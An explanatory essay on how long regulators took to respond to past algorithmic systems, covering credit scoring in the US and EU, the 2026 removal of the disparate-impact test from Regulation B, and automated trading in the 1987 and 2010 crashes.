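# How long regulators took to respond to past algorithmic systems

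## What counts as a regulatory response, and how to time it

Governments have dealt with algorithmic systems for decades. Lenders use software to score loan applicants, trading firms to buy and sell shares, social media companies to choose what each user sees, and welfare agencies to work out who owes money back. Most people affected never see the software and could not check how it works if they did. Once such a system begins to affect many people, how long does it take before someone can inspect it and require changes to it?

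Many people who expect AI to improve gradually conclude that institutions will see problems early and have time to correct them. This assumes that institutions act quickly enough. We can check that assumption against how long regulators took to respond to past algorithmic systems.

### Five dates, and sometimes a sixth

How long regulation took depends on when one starts and stops counting, and a system's history offers several reasonable choices. Five of these points matter most. The right-hand column applies them to an invented product, a score that letting agents buy to rank would-be tenants.

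| Date | What fixes it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The system begins to make or shape real decisions about people or markets, beyond a trial | 2001: letting agents start using the score |
| First documented harm | The earliest public record, from outside the operator, that the system is hurting people or markets | 2005: a newspaper shows that the score mixes up people who share a name |
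| First official finding | A regulator, auditor, court or public inquiry first concludes that the system does harm or breaks a rule | 2006: a housing ombudsman confirms the mix-ups |
| First binding rule | The first law, regulation or court ruling that constrains the system | 2007: a new law obliges the company to correct errors |
| Effective oversight | A body with power to inspect the system and compel change has used that power, and the practice has changed | 2016: a regulator examines the software and orders better matching, and the mix-ups largely stop |

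A response lag is the time between two of these dates. In the invented history, a minister could say that the law came two years after the problem came to light (2005 to 2007). A critic could say it took six years, counting from deployment (2001 to 2007). A tenant wrongly rejected because of the score in 2014 would care more about the 15 years from deployment to effective oversight (2001 to 2016). All three figures are correct, but a lag quoted without both of its dates can support almost any view of how well the regulators did.

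Some histories need a sixth date, when a government or court weakened or reversed a rule. Suppose a court struck down the invented law in 2019 and the mix-ups returned. Tenants would then have had effective oversight for about three years, and a count that stopped in 2016 would not show that this oversight had ended.

Dating the first harm and the deployment both takes some judgement. Harm usually begins before anyone documents it, so counting from the first documented harm makes regulators look faster than they would seem to the victims. Complaints recorded only in the company's own files do not count as documented harm, because nobody outside the company could act on them. A system may be deployed to a handful of customers for years before it reaches millions, and a regulator who ignored it while it was small was not obviously negligent.

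### Why a law, a fine and a changed practice are different endpoints

Britain's first asbestos regulations changed little. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain introduced the world's first controls on the dust in 1931, after a government study found the lung disease asbestosis in about a quarter of the 363 workers it examined. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, the regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. New regulations followed in 1969. The lag from first documented harm to first binding rule was 33 years. Effective oversight came no earlier than 1969, at least 71 years after Deane's report, and arguably later, because in the 1970s a parliamentary ombudsman was still criticising the factory inspectors for failing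 to enforce the rules at a plant in Yorkshire.

A fine is another possible endpoint. It shows that a regulator had a rule and was willing to use it, but the company can pay and leave the system as it was. A company may also fix its software after bad press, with no regulator involved. In that case nobody outside the company had the power to demand the change, and the company is free to reverse it. Under the definition in the table, neither a fine alone nor a voluntary fix counts as effective oversight.

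*Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for digital systems, much can go wrong between making a rule and enforcing it. Someone has to turn a broad command such as "don't discriminate" into something that engineers can build and inspectors can check, and in practice companies have much of the discretion over how to do that.

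Algorithms add a complication that asbestos did not have. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) divide a system's life into three stages: before training (when developers fit the model to data), between training and deployment, and after deployment. They then separate "rule timing", the stage that a legal rule targets, from "scrutiny timing", the stage at which someone assesses compliance. These can be years apart. For example, a law might require every credit model to meet a fairness standard before its first loan, but the regulator might not test the model until it has been in use for a decade. The model would then operate under a binding rule without effective oversight for at least ten years.

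Older general law also makes it harder to date the first binding rule. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators rarely need new statutes for new technologies, because the law of torts, contract, fraud and due process already applies to them. Defamation law, for instance, can reach false statements that a chatbot generates about a person. If Dickinson is right, the binding rule often predates the system, and the lag from deployment to first binding rule can be zero. Dickinson also considers haste a greater danger than delay, because technology-specific laws tend to entrench the largest firms and then become outdated. On this view, a long wait for a technology-specific statute may not be a failure.

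Dickinson is partly right, because a history that counts only new statutes will overstate the delay, sometimes badly. But the argument is about which laws are available, and an available law may go unused. A tenant rejected because of the invented score in 2003 might have had a good negligence claim but no way of learning that the score existed. It seems fairest to record that the older law existed, but to count it as the first binding rule only from when it actually constrained the system, which is usually when a court or agency first applied it.

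### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars have two standard explanations for late regulation. One is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law can follow. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Lyria Bennett Moses in 2007 and to Gary Marchant and colleagues in 2011. "The Pacing Problem" is also the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which Marchant edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Larry Downes had already written in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that it is a law of modern life that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

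The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. It gives the example of some AI regulations that set safety duties according to how much computing went into training a model. These rules may already be becoming less effective, because developers have since learned to make models more capable by using extra computing when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count.

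The Collingridge dilemma, set out in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), concerns knowledge more than speed. A technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody can predict its social consequences then. Once the bad consequences are plain, the technology has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

A post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to most internet regulation, says the Collingridge dilemma mostly restates the pacing problem and presents precaution as the solution without arguing for it. But the two ideas imply different delays. If lawmaking is slow, the long delay should fall between the first official finding and the first binding rule. If Collingridge is right, there should be one long delay between deployment and the first documented harm, and another between the rule and effective oversight,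 because by then operators and customers have come to rely on the system. The total time from deployment to effective oversight is not enough to distinguish these patterns.

According to the same post, both ideas make technology sound unstoppable, even though governments can use new technology too and societies have generally adapted by muddling through. That may well be true, but muddling through can be very slow, and for British asbestos workers it took most of a century.

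### Earlier attempts to define and measure the delay

Packin and Bagby (2020), in *Closing the RegTech Lag Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation*, named the delay "RegLag". The term was meant to be broader than "law lag", which covers only law that trails new technology. They define RegLag as the time from the "detectable initiation" of an activity that may need regulating to an "effective regulatory response". Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Closing the "RegLag" Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation* (2020), instead ends the delay when someone announces or adopts a response. For British asbestos, the looser ending gives 1931 and the stricter one gives 1969 or later. The published article, *RegTech and Predictive Lawmaking* (Bagby and Packin, 2021), uses the stricter ending and lists obstacles that slow regulators, including missing legal authority,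 rivalry between agencies, a Congress disinclined to act and a lack of expertise. The word "detectable" is a problem for algorithms because, if a company keeps its software secret, the count may not start until long after the harm began.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes something closer to a measuring scheme. The paper is about robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body, and it divides the delay into three parts:

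- **Observational lag** lasts until deployment, and its effects on the tasks that workers do, become reliably visible. Possible indicators are how often operators report, how late the reports arrive and what share of deployments they cover.
- **Institutional lag** runs from a verified signal of trouble to a substantive response.
- **Distributive lag** runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

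Unlike most writers on the subject, Liu defines a "substantive" response. It must change an enforceable obligation, open a formal regulatory or competition review, activate a funded adjustment scheme or deliver material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end the institutional lag. A formal review does, even if nothing comes of it, so this is still a lower bar than effective oversight. Liu also points out that a regulator may act promptly on every deployment it knows about and still be far behind, if reports cover only a small share of deployments. Liu leaves testing these indicators to later work.

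Measurements exist for only one part of the process, the writing of US federal rules, and they vary greatly with the starting date. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed 16 rules from initiation to final text in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Jason Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee of the University of Wisconsin instead started from the announcement of a draft rule. They found a median of 12 months and a mean of 18, which they considered "remarkably little time", according to The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking's efficiency*. The samples also differ, so the starting date may not explain the whole gap. But a count from the draft excludes all the earlier work, which officials told GAO is of indeterminate length and sometimes a major portion of the process.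 Neither count includes the years before an agency takes up the problem. Rulemaking is slower in some fields. In a separate review of US workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010, GAO found an average of more than seven years and a maximum of 19.

The four-year figure deserves less weight than it often gets. Cohen and colleagues give it as the average for ordinary US rulemaking today, but it comes from 16 rules that agencies finished between 2006 and 2008, which GAO warned were not representative. GAO used case studies because the agencies could supply little systematic data on their own timing.

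Other researchers have started from the hazard. For *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency asked contributors to date the first credible scientific warning in each of 14 case studies, then the main actions or failures to act that followed. For asbestos, the agency counts 100 years from Deane's report in 1898 to Britain's decision to ban white asbestos in 1998. Authorities had at some time wrongly regarded all 14 hazards as harmless. The agency also invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but none of their suggestions held up well enough to include. Because the cases were chosen this way, they show how long a delay can last but can't be used to estimate the typical delay.

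The best measurements come from medicine. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records and the medical literature for each drug's launch, first reported adverse reaction and first withdrawal in any country. The median was eight years from launch to first report, six years from first report to first withdrawal, and 18 years from launch to withdrawal. (Medians of skewed data generally don't add up.) For drugs launched after 1960, the figures were four, three and ten years. These figures slightly understate the delay because they stop at the first country's withdrawal, though only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and because they leave out harmful drugs that no country withdrew.

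Reports of harm came sooner for newer drugs, but quicker reports did not lead to correspondingly quicker withdrawals. This matters beyond medicine because the gradual-progress argument depends on problems being corrected early as well as noticed early.

No comparable count seems to exist for algorithmic systems. Medicines have recorded launch dates and a literature in which doctors report problems, and most algorithms have had neither. Even for medical products, where records are good, measurement is patchy. *The Impact of US Medical Product Regulatory Complexity on Innovation* (Daizadeh, 2022) notes that the typical time from a new law to the official guidance that follows it is "currently unknown". There are large collections of AI laws and policies, but *exploring known unknowns in the ai regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that they count activity and not results.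 Georgetown University's AGORA database, for example, catalogues more than 950 governance documents. A researcher could learn from it that a rule exists, but not whether any operator changed its system because of the rule. Finding that out requires going through individual histories, and there are too few of them to yield a reliable average.

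## Credit scoring in the United States, 1958 to 2026

Until the late 1950s, American loan officers relied mostly on experience to decide who could borrow, and two officers might reach opposite decisions about the same person. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac started Fair, Isaac and Company in 1956, and in 1958 it sold its first credit scoring system to the lender American Investments. Later versions now help lenders decide who gets a mortgage, a car loan or a credit card, and at what price. Regulators have had almost 70 years to respond, far longer than they have had with automated trading or social media feeds.

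### How a scorecard works

A scorecard is a table that assigns points to facts about a loan applicant. To build one, the lender's statisticians compare the records of past borrowers who repaid with those of borrowers who defaulted, and work out which facts best distinguish the two groups. An applicant earns more points for answers associated with repayment. The lender adds up the points and approves anyone whose total reaches a cut-off, which it sets according to how many defaults it will accept. Statisticians usually scale the points so that a fixed number of them doubles the odds of repayment. For example, if 20 points double the odds, and 12 people repay for every one who defaults at a score of 90, then 24 repay for every one who defaults at 110.

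Here is an invented scorecard with a cut-off of 90, applied to three invented people. Dana is 24, Ruth is 58, and Amir, also 58, moved to the United States last year.

| Attribute | Points available | Dana | Ruth | Amir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest credit account | Under 2 years: 5; 2 to 10 years: 20; over 10 years: 40 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 45; one: 20; more: 0 | 45 | 20 | 45 |
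| Share of credit limit in use | Under 30%: 35; 30% to 70%: 20; over 70%: 5 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | | 85 | 95 | 85 |
| Decision | | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

The scorecard does not include age or national origin. But nobody aged 24 has had a credit card for 25 years, and Amir's accounts abroad do not appear in American credit records. The lender turns down two people who have not missed a payment and approves one who has. An attribute that stands in for another in this way is called a proxy.

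Whether the result is unfair depends on why the attribute predicts repayment. People with long credit histories may repay more reliably than others of the same age, in which case the length of the history adds information beyond age. Or a long history may predict repayment only because older people tend to have one and repay more reliably, in which case the lender is in effect scoring age. Nobody can tell which is true from the scorecard alone, because that takes data on the protected trait itself, which hardly anyone had for decades.

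### Rules before evidence, 1970 to 1980

Congress passed the first relevant law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, in 1970. It gave people the right to learn what was in their credit files and to dispute errors. The law constrained the data that went into a score but not the formula.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance. Congress was concerned with lending in general, including the habit of refusing married women credit in their own names. The Act applied to scorecards because it covered all lenders, however they made their decisions. Once it took effect in October 1975, lenders could no longer award applicants points for being male or married.

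In January 1977, the Federal Reserve, which then wrote the rules under the Act, issued a revised Regulation B. It included the effects test, which the Supreme Court had developed for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). According to official commentary reproduced in the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a lender's practice may be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the lender intends no harm. The lender can defend the practice by showing that it meets a legitimate business need, unless a less unequal method could reasonably have met that need equally well. The test applied to every kind of lending decision.

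Regulation B also contained a standard written for scoring. The 1976 Act let a scoring system take age into account if the system was statistically sound, and the Federal Reserve had to define what that meant. Sandra Braunstein, who ran its consumer affairs division, described the definition to Congress decades later. As Braunstein (2010), in *Credit scoring*, explained, a sound system must:

- rest on data comparing creditworthy with uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period
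- serve a legitimate business purpose, such as reducing bad debts
- use accepted statistical methods, both to build the system and to check it
- undergo the same checks again from time to time.

A lender whose system met the one standard written for scorecards could score age directly, as long as it did not count being 62 or older against an applicant. With any other system, a lender could consider age only as evidence about something else, such as why an applicant's employment record was short. The standard therefore mostly gave lenders a permission, and the prohibitions came from general lending law.

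Measured from 1958, the first binding rule took 16 years (1974), and the rule that mentions scoring took 19 (1977). Neither figure shows much about how quickly regulators noticed a problem with scoring, because Congress was mainly responding to other problems.

Both rules came before the first clear public record of a scorecard harming someone, which dates from no later than 1979. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil*, a white woman living in a mostly Black part of Atlanta sued the company for refusing her a credit card, partly because its scoring system gave her ZIP code a low rating. She used the effects test to argue that rating neighbourhoods in this way discriminated by race. She lost in 1980 because her statistics did not persuade the judge that the ratings disadvantaged Black applicants more than others.

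### The Federal Reserve's study of 2007

Each early scorecard was built for a single lender. In 1989 Fair, Isaac introduced the FICO score, a general-purpose score that any lender could buy and that relied only on a person's credit bureau file. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, recommended it for home loans, and it soon became standard there too.

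Regulators look much faster if the count starts in 1989, when the FICO score appeared. Regulation B was already 12 years old by then, so the lag from deployment to first binding rule was zero. This supports Dickinson's argument that older law often already covers a new technology.

Borrowers had no federal right to see their credit scores until the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003, which let them buy the scores for a reasonable fee. The Act came 14 years after the FICO score and 45 years after the first scorecard. In January 2010 regulators issued further rules for lenders that charge riskier borrowers more, and Braunstein expected the rules to give many more people their scores for free.

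The 2003 Act also ordered the Federal Reserve to study how credit scoring affected different groups. There was little earlier research, partly because regulators enforcing anti-discrimination law generally barred lenders from recording an applicant's race or other protected traits, except for mortgages. Although this made it harder for loan officers to discriminate, it also made it harder to check scorecards for discrimination.

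The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) used the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people. The Social Security Administration supplied their race, sex, age and national origin, which it could do because the Federal Reserve is a federal agency. Federal Reserve staff took each person's scores from June 2003 and checked who fell seriously behind on payments over the next 18 months. They had no access to any company's scoring model, so they built their own, which used 19 of the 312 characteristics in the credit records and predicted about as well as commercial scores.

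On a scale where 50 is the middle of the population, the average credit score was 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 54.8 for Asian people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. People under 30 averaged 34.3, and people 62 or over averaged 68.1. Differences in age, marital status, neighbourhood and estimated income accounted for more than half of the gap between Black and white people and about three-quarters of the gap between Hispanic and white people.

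The scores predicted repayment within every group. On average, Black borrowers fell behind more often than other people with the same score, so the scores did not understate how reliably Black borrowers repaid. Wealth and employment history, which the records lacked, might explain some of the difference.

The staff reasoned that a characteristic that predicts default only because it is a proxy for race should stop being useful in a model built from people of a single race. They rebuilt their model using only non-Hispanic white borrowers, and separately using all borrowers, with an explicit adjustment for race. Average scores hardly changed, and the staff concluded that the model's characteristics were not acting as proxies for race.

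The results for age were different. Length of credit history was partly a proxy for age, but it also predicted repayment in its own right. When the staff removed the average age of accounts from the scorecard for people with clean records, scores rose by 5.4 points for people under 30 and by 6.7 for recent immigrants. When they instead rebuilt the whole model to neutralise age, young people's scores fell slightly and older people's rose, so the ordinary model had, if anything, given length of credit history too little weight. On this evidence, the lender in the invented example had a fair statistical reason to mark Dana down. It had less reason to mark Amir down, because recent immigrants repaid somewhat better than their scores predicted.

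The study covered only 18 months of a fairly good economy and had no repayment data on people whom lenders had refused. Apart from the race- and age-neutral rebuilds, the staff mostly added or removed characteristics one at a time. The Federal Reserve itself observed that credit characteristics overlap so much that when one is removed, the others make up for it, so this method can miss a disadvantage that several characteristics produce together. The staff did not search for a quite different combination that would predict as well with smaller gaps, and whether one exists is the most important question under the effects test.

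The Federal Reserve's 2007 study was the closest thing to a first official finding on credit scoring as a whole. It came 49 years after scoring was first deployed in 1958 and 30 years after the 1977 effects test, which it could have informed. Its conclusions were mostly favourable to scoring. The Federal Reserve said the ideal study would have compared access to credit before and after scoring arrived, but that scoring had been in use too long for this to be possible.

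### What examiners changed, and what they didn't

A lawsuit like Cherry's depends on someone suspecting discrimination and being able to prove it, but bank examiners can ask to see a scorecard even if no one has complained.

The Federal Reserve's examiners were checking banks' credit scoring systems for discrimination by 2010 at the latest. According to Braunstein, they went through every factor in a bank's own system, checked that none was a protected trait other than age, and asked whether any might be a proxy for a protected trait or have an unjustified effect on a protected group. If they had doubts about a factor, they looked at how well it predicted default and whether another could replace it. If the bank had bought the score from another company, the bank had to get the information from that company.

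In 2011 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress had created after the financial crisis, took over Regulation B. The bureau could examine large banks and many nonbank lenders.

Examinations are confidential, so for years outsiders knew little about whether they worked. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) provides the first detailed account, based on 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee from a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending, and most described a set procedure for testing models. Typically the lender first rates a model by how directly it affects customers. It then sorts the possible inputs, sometimes into green, yellow and red lists, and runs statistical tests for unequal outcomes on the riskiest models. Lenders don't usually know a customer's race, so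 many estimate it from surname and address, a method the CFPB had indicated was acceptable.

A lawyer at one lender told the researchers that the company searched for less discriminatory models more to avoid an unpleasant examination than to avoid litigation. Its staff worried more about regulators, the lawyer said, "because we go through fair lending exams all the time". One engineer said that firms tested for race and sex but weren't very interested in the other protected traits, because the regulators seemed satisfied with that.

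Testing did not always change which model a lender used. When a fair-lending team found a fairer alternative, business executives could reject it and accept the legal risk. Some lenders would not accept any loss of accuracy. One vendor found this inconsistent, because the same lenders might let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it. Several interviewees described teams that mainly wrote documents justifying the gap to the regulator. Some also said that model builders weren't allowed to see the discrimination test results, so they might know that they had to change a model but not how.

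Lenders also varied widely in how they searched for alternatives. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those within 1 or 2 per cent of the best performance. Most removed one input at a time and retrained, much as the Federal Reserve had done for part of its 2007 study. Many interviewees thought this method no longer worked on complex models. Some blamed the regulators, who had never said how much accuracy a lender should be willing to give up for a fairer model.

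The study relies on the recollections of people who agreed to talk, and the researchers did not interview anyone from small lenders or state regulators. The number of refused applicants who would have got loans under better models is also hard to estimate from interviews. But the interviewees had little reason to exaggerate how easily their own employers could ignore them, so this part of the study is fairly convincing.

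Black and colleagues point out that fair-lending law applies to firms that provide credit, not to firms that sell credit scores. Examiners could question a bank about a FICO score, but this reached the company that designed the score only indirectly.

The examinations were therefore partly effective oversight. A body with the power to inspect scorecards did so, and lenders began testing routinely, but they did not reliably deploy the fairer models they found. In the table, each lag starts in 1958.

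| Date | Event | Years since 1958 | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Fair Credit Reporting Act | 12 | Credit files |
| 1974 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act: first binding rule | 16 | Lending in general |
| 1976 | Congress extends the Act to race and other traits | 18 | Lending in general, with one clause on scoring and age |
| 1977 | Regulation B: effects test and standard for sound scoring systems | 19 | The test at lending in general, the standard at scoring |
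| By 1979 | First documented harm | 21 | |
| 2003 | Right to buy one's score; Congress orders a study | 45 | Scoring |
| 2007 | Federal Reserve study: nearest thing to a first official finding | 49 | Scoring |
| By 2010 | Examiners review scorecards: partial effective oversight | 52 | Lending in general |
| 2011 | CFPB takes over Regulation B | 53 | Lending in general |

The 52-year lag is an upper limit, because examiners probably began looking at scorecards some years before Braunstein described the practice to Congress.

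### The removal of the effects test in 2026

The CFPB stopped checking for unintended discrimination before it changed any rule. Black and colleagues describe a memo in which the agency said it would no longer pursue bias cases based only on statistical evidence. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever they could. The CFPB proposed removing the effects test that November. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the final rule unchanged on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July.

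The rulemaking took just over five months from proposal to final rule, less than half the 12-month median that Yackee and Yackee found for federal rules, measured from the draft. The effects test had lasted 49 years, from 1977 to 2026.

Under the new wording, a neutral-looking practice breaks the rule only if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour a protected group. This is a large change for scorecards, because almost nobody builds one in order to discriminate. The software finds whatever predicts repayment, and any unequal effect is usually a by-product. A lender that knowingly rejected an equally accurate model that refused fewer people like Amir could have broken the old rule. It would be safe under the new one unless someone could prove intent.

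The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) rests mainly on the wording of the statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers unintended discrimination, giving great weight to the Act's phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which refers to results. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase and only forbids lenders to "discriminate" on the basis of the listed traits. The CFPB argues that in 1977 the Federal Reserve relied entirely on congressional committee reports, which are not law. It also worries that lenders might start taking race into account to avoid liability, and that they might avoid new methods that could widen access to credit.

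Critics reply that *Griggs* itself used "on the basis of" to describe the effects test, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind a few years later. The committee reports of 1975 and 1976 say that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a lender's practices. Critics also point to the Act's section on punitive damages, under which courts consider how far a violation was intentional. That section seems to assume that some violations are not. According to one group that opposed the change, Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination.

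Their best argument probably comes from the same 2015 decision. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans also covers unintended effects, although that section has no wording about results and closely resembles the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB answers that the home-loan section exempts property appraisers, that this exemption would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit law has no similar exemption. This answer is respectable but narrow. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the credit law covers unintended discrimination and two more have assumed it, though without much analysis of the text.

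The practical worries are harder to assess. Opponents noted that the CFPB gave no example of a lender adopting racial preferences to avoid liability. But some lenders complained that examiners measured disparate impact inconsistently, which fits what interviewees told Black and colleagues about unclear guidance. Clearer guidance would have been another way to address that complaint.

On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued over the new rule in Washington, together with the community lending coalition Rise Economy and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders test for discrimination. They allege that the rule contradicts the statute and that the CFPB rushed it through. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), they also dispute whether Russell Vought is lawfully the bureau's acting director. They did not ask the judge to suspend the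 rule while the case proceeds, which Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, called noteworthy. Judge Beryl Howell has scheduled written arguments until 12 January 2027, by which time the rule will have been in force for almost six months. Consumer Finance Monitor says the losing side will probably appeal and the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

A second lawsuit followed on 29 October 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed it in federal court in Massachusetts, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

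Other laws against unintended discrimination still apply. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its own regulation on disparate impact, but it cannot repeal the Act or the Supreme Court's reading of it. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers must rely mainly on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. Maryland added a discriminatory-effects rule to its fair housing law in May 2026. A borrower can still bring a claim under the federal credit law, but would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of it.

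Banks may test their models less now that the CFPB has cut back federal examinations. The people Black and colleagues interviewed said they tested models because of examinations much more than lawsuits. One anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks would barely change their compliance programmes, since states and private plaintiffs could still sue them, but that may be too optimistic. Large banks with many mortgages will probably go on testing for now, while a lender that offers only credit cards or personal loans has less reason to, particularly in a state with weak laws.

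### The European Union's SCHUFA ruling

European law instead addressed credit scoring through data protection. In one case, SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method only in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

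On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision about a person if the lender "draws strongly" on it. EU data protection law forbids such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It also generally gives people the right to contest the result and have a human review it.

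The court applied a provision that had been in force since May 2018, five and a half years before the ruling. An EU directive of 1995 already contained a similar right, so the delay was 28 years if counted from then. In both the United States and the EU, a general law covered scoring long before anyone established how it applied. The European ruling applies to the company that calculates the score, which American fair-lending law does not. The ruling gives people a way to challenge a decision, but it does not require anyone to test whether a score disadvantages a particular group. The EU's AI Act goes further by classifying most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

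## Automated stock trading after the crashes of 1987 and 2010

In the early 1980s, large American investors began using computers to buy or sell baskets of shares at once, a practice called program trading. People usually chose the strategy, and software worked out the orders and sent many of them straight to the exchange. By the late 2000s, software often decided when to trade as well. High-frequency trading firms used it to place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, held most positions only briefly, and tried to end each day with almost none. In January 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share and options markets, cited estimates that such firms accounted for half or more of American share trading.

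When automated trading went wrong in 1987 and 2010, the whole country could watch prices fall, whereas lenders using credit scorecards turn people down one at a time, and an unfair refusal seldom makes the news. New rules followed within about a year of the first crash and within five weeks of the second. It took another 14 years to build a system that could show regulators who had traded what.

### October 1987 and the first circuit breakers

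Pension funds used one form of program trading, portfolio insurance, to limit their losses in a falling market. Each fund followed a formula under which it sold stock index futures as share prices dropped, and sold more if they dropped further. These futures are contracts whose value follows an index of shares such as the S&P 500. This can work well for one fund, but when many funds follow similar formulas, each fund's sales push prices down and lead the others to sell.

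After stocks fell sharply over two days in September 1986, the SEC's staff studied trading linked to stock indexes and concluded in March 1987 that the main cause of the fall was investors' changing view of the economy. Seven months later, on 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall.

A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that portfolio insurers had sold about $4 billion of index futures on the day of the 1987 crash, and it blamed a handful of large sellers for much of the selling pressure. The economist Richard Roll was sceptical of this explanation because 19 of the 23 national stock markets he compared fell by more than 20 per cent in October 1987, and most of the 23 had little computerised trading. Portfolio insurance probably made the American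 fall faster, but it can't explain why markets fell almost everywhere.

The task force recommended circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices move too far too fast. The exchanges introduced them in October 1988. All share trading would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. Futures on the S&P 500 had begun trading in 1982, which made portfolio insurance practical on a large scale. If deployment is counted from 1982, the first binding rule aimed at the problem came six years later.

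The circuit breakers' limits were set in points, so as share prices rose, smaller percentage falls could trigger them. In 1988 a fall of 250 points was about 12 per cent of the Dow. The exchanges later raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, but share prices rose faster. When the breakers first halted trading, on 27 October 1997, the Dow had lost less than 5 per cent. In 1998 the exchanges replaced these with limits of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The 10 per cent breaker applied only until 2.30 in the afternoon.

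### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The SEC shares oversight of these markets with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Their staffs published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, in September 2010. It remains the standard account of what people now call the flash crash.

Investors had been nervous all day about Greece's debts. By 2.30 pm, New York time, offers to buy the E-mini, the most heavily traded S&P 500 future, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion.

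At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. It used an algorithm set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts using a mixture of people and software.

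High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but they did not want to hold the contracts for long. Between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000 contracts, while trading nearly 140,000 in all, many with one another. This pushed up the volume, so the fund company's algorithm sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, its sales target for the next minute would be 900. If traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, the target would rise to 2,700, even though there were no new buyers.

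In 14 seconds just after 2.45, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts and ended with only about 200 more than they started with. Offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. Buyers then returned, and the E-mini's price began to recover.

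By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Trading firms that normally quote prices all day had set their systems to pause when prices moved sharply, and many of those systems paused. Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and others withdrew. In some shares this left only "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices such as one cent or $100,000 that firms posted because the rules required them to quote something. Customers whose orders accepted any available price then traded at those prices, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a cent.

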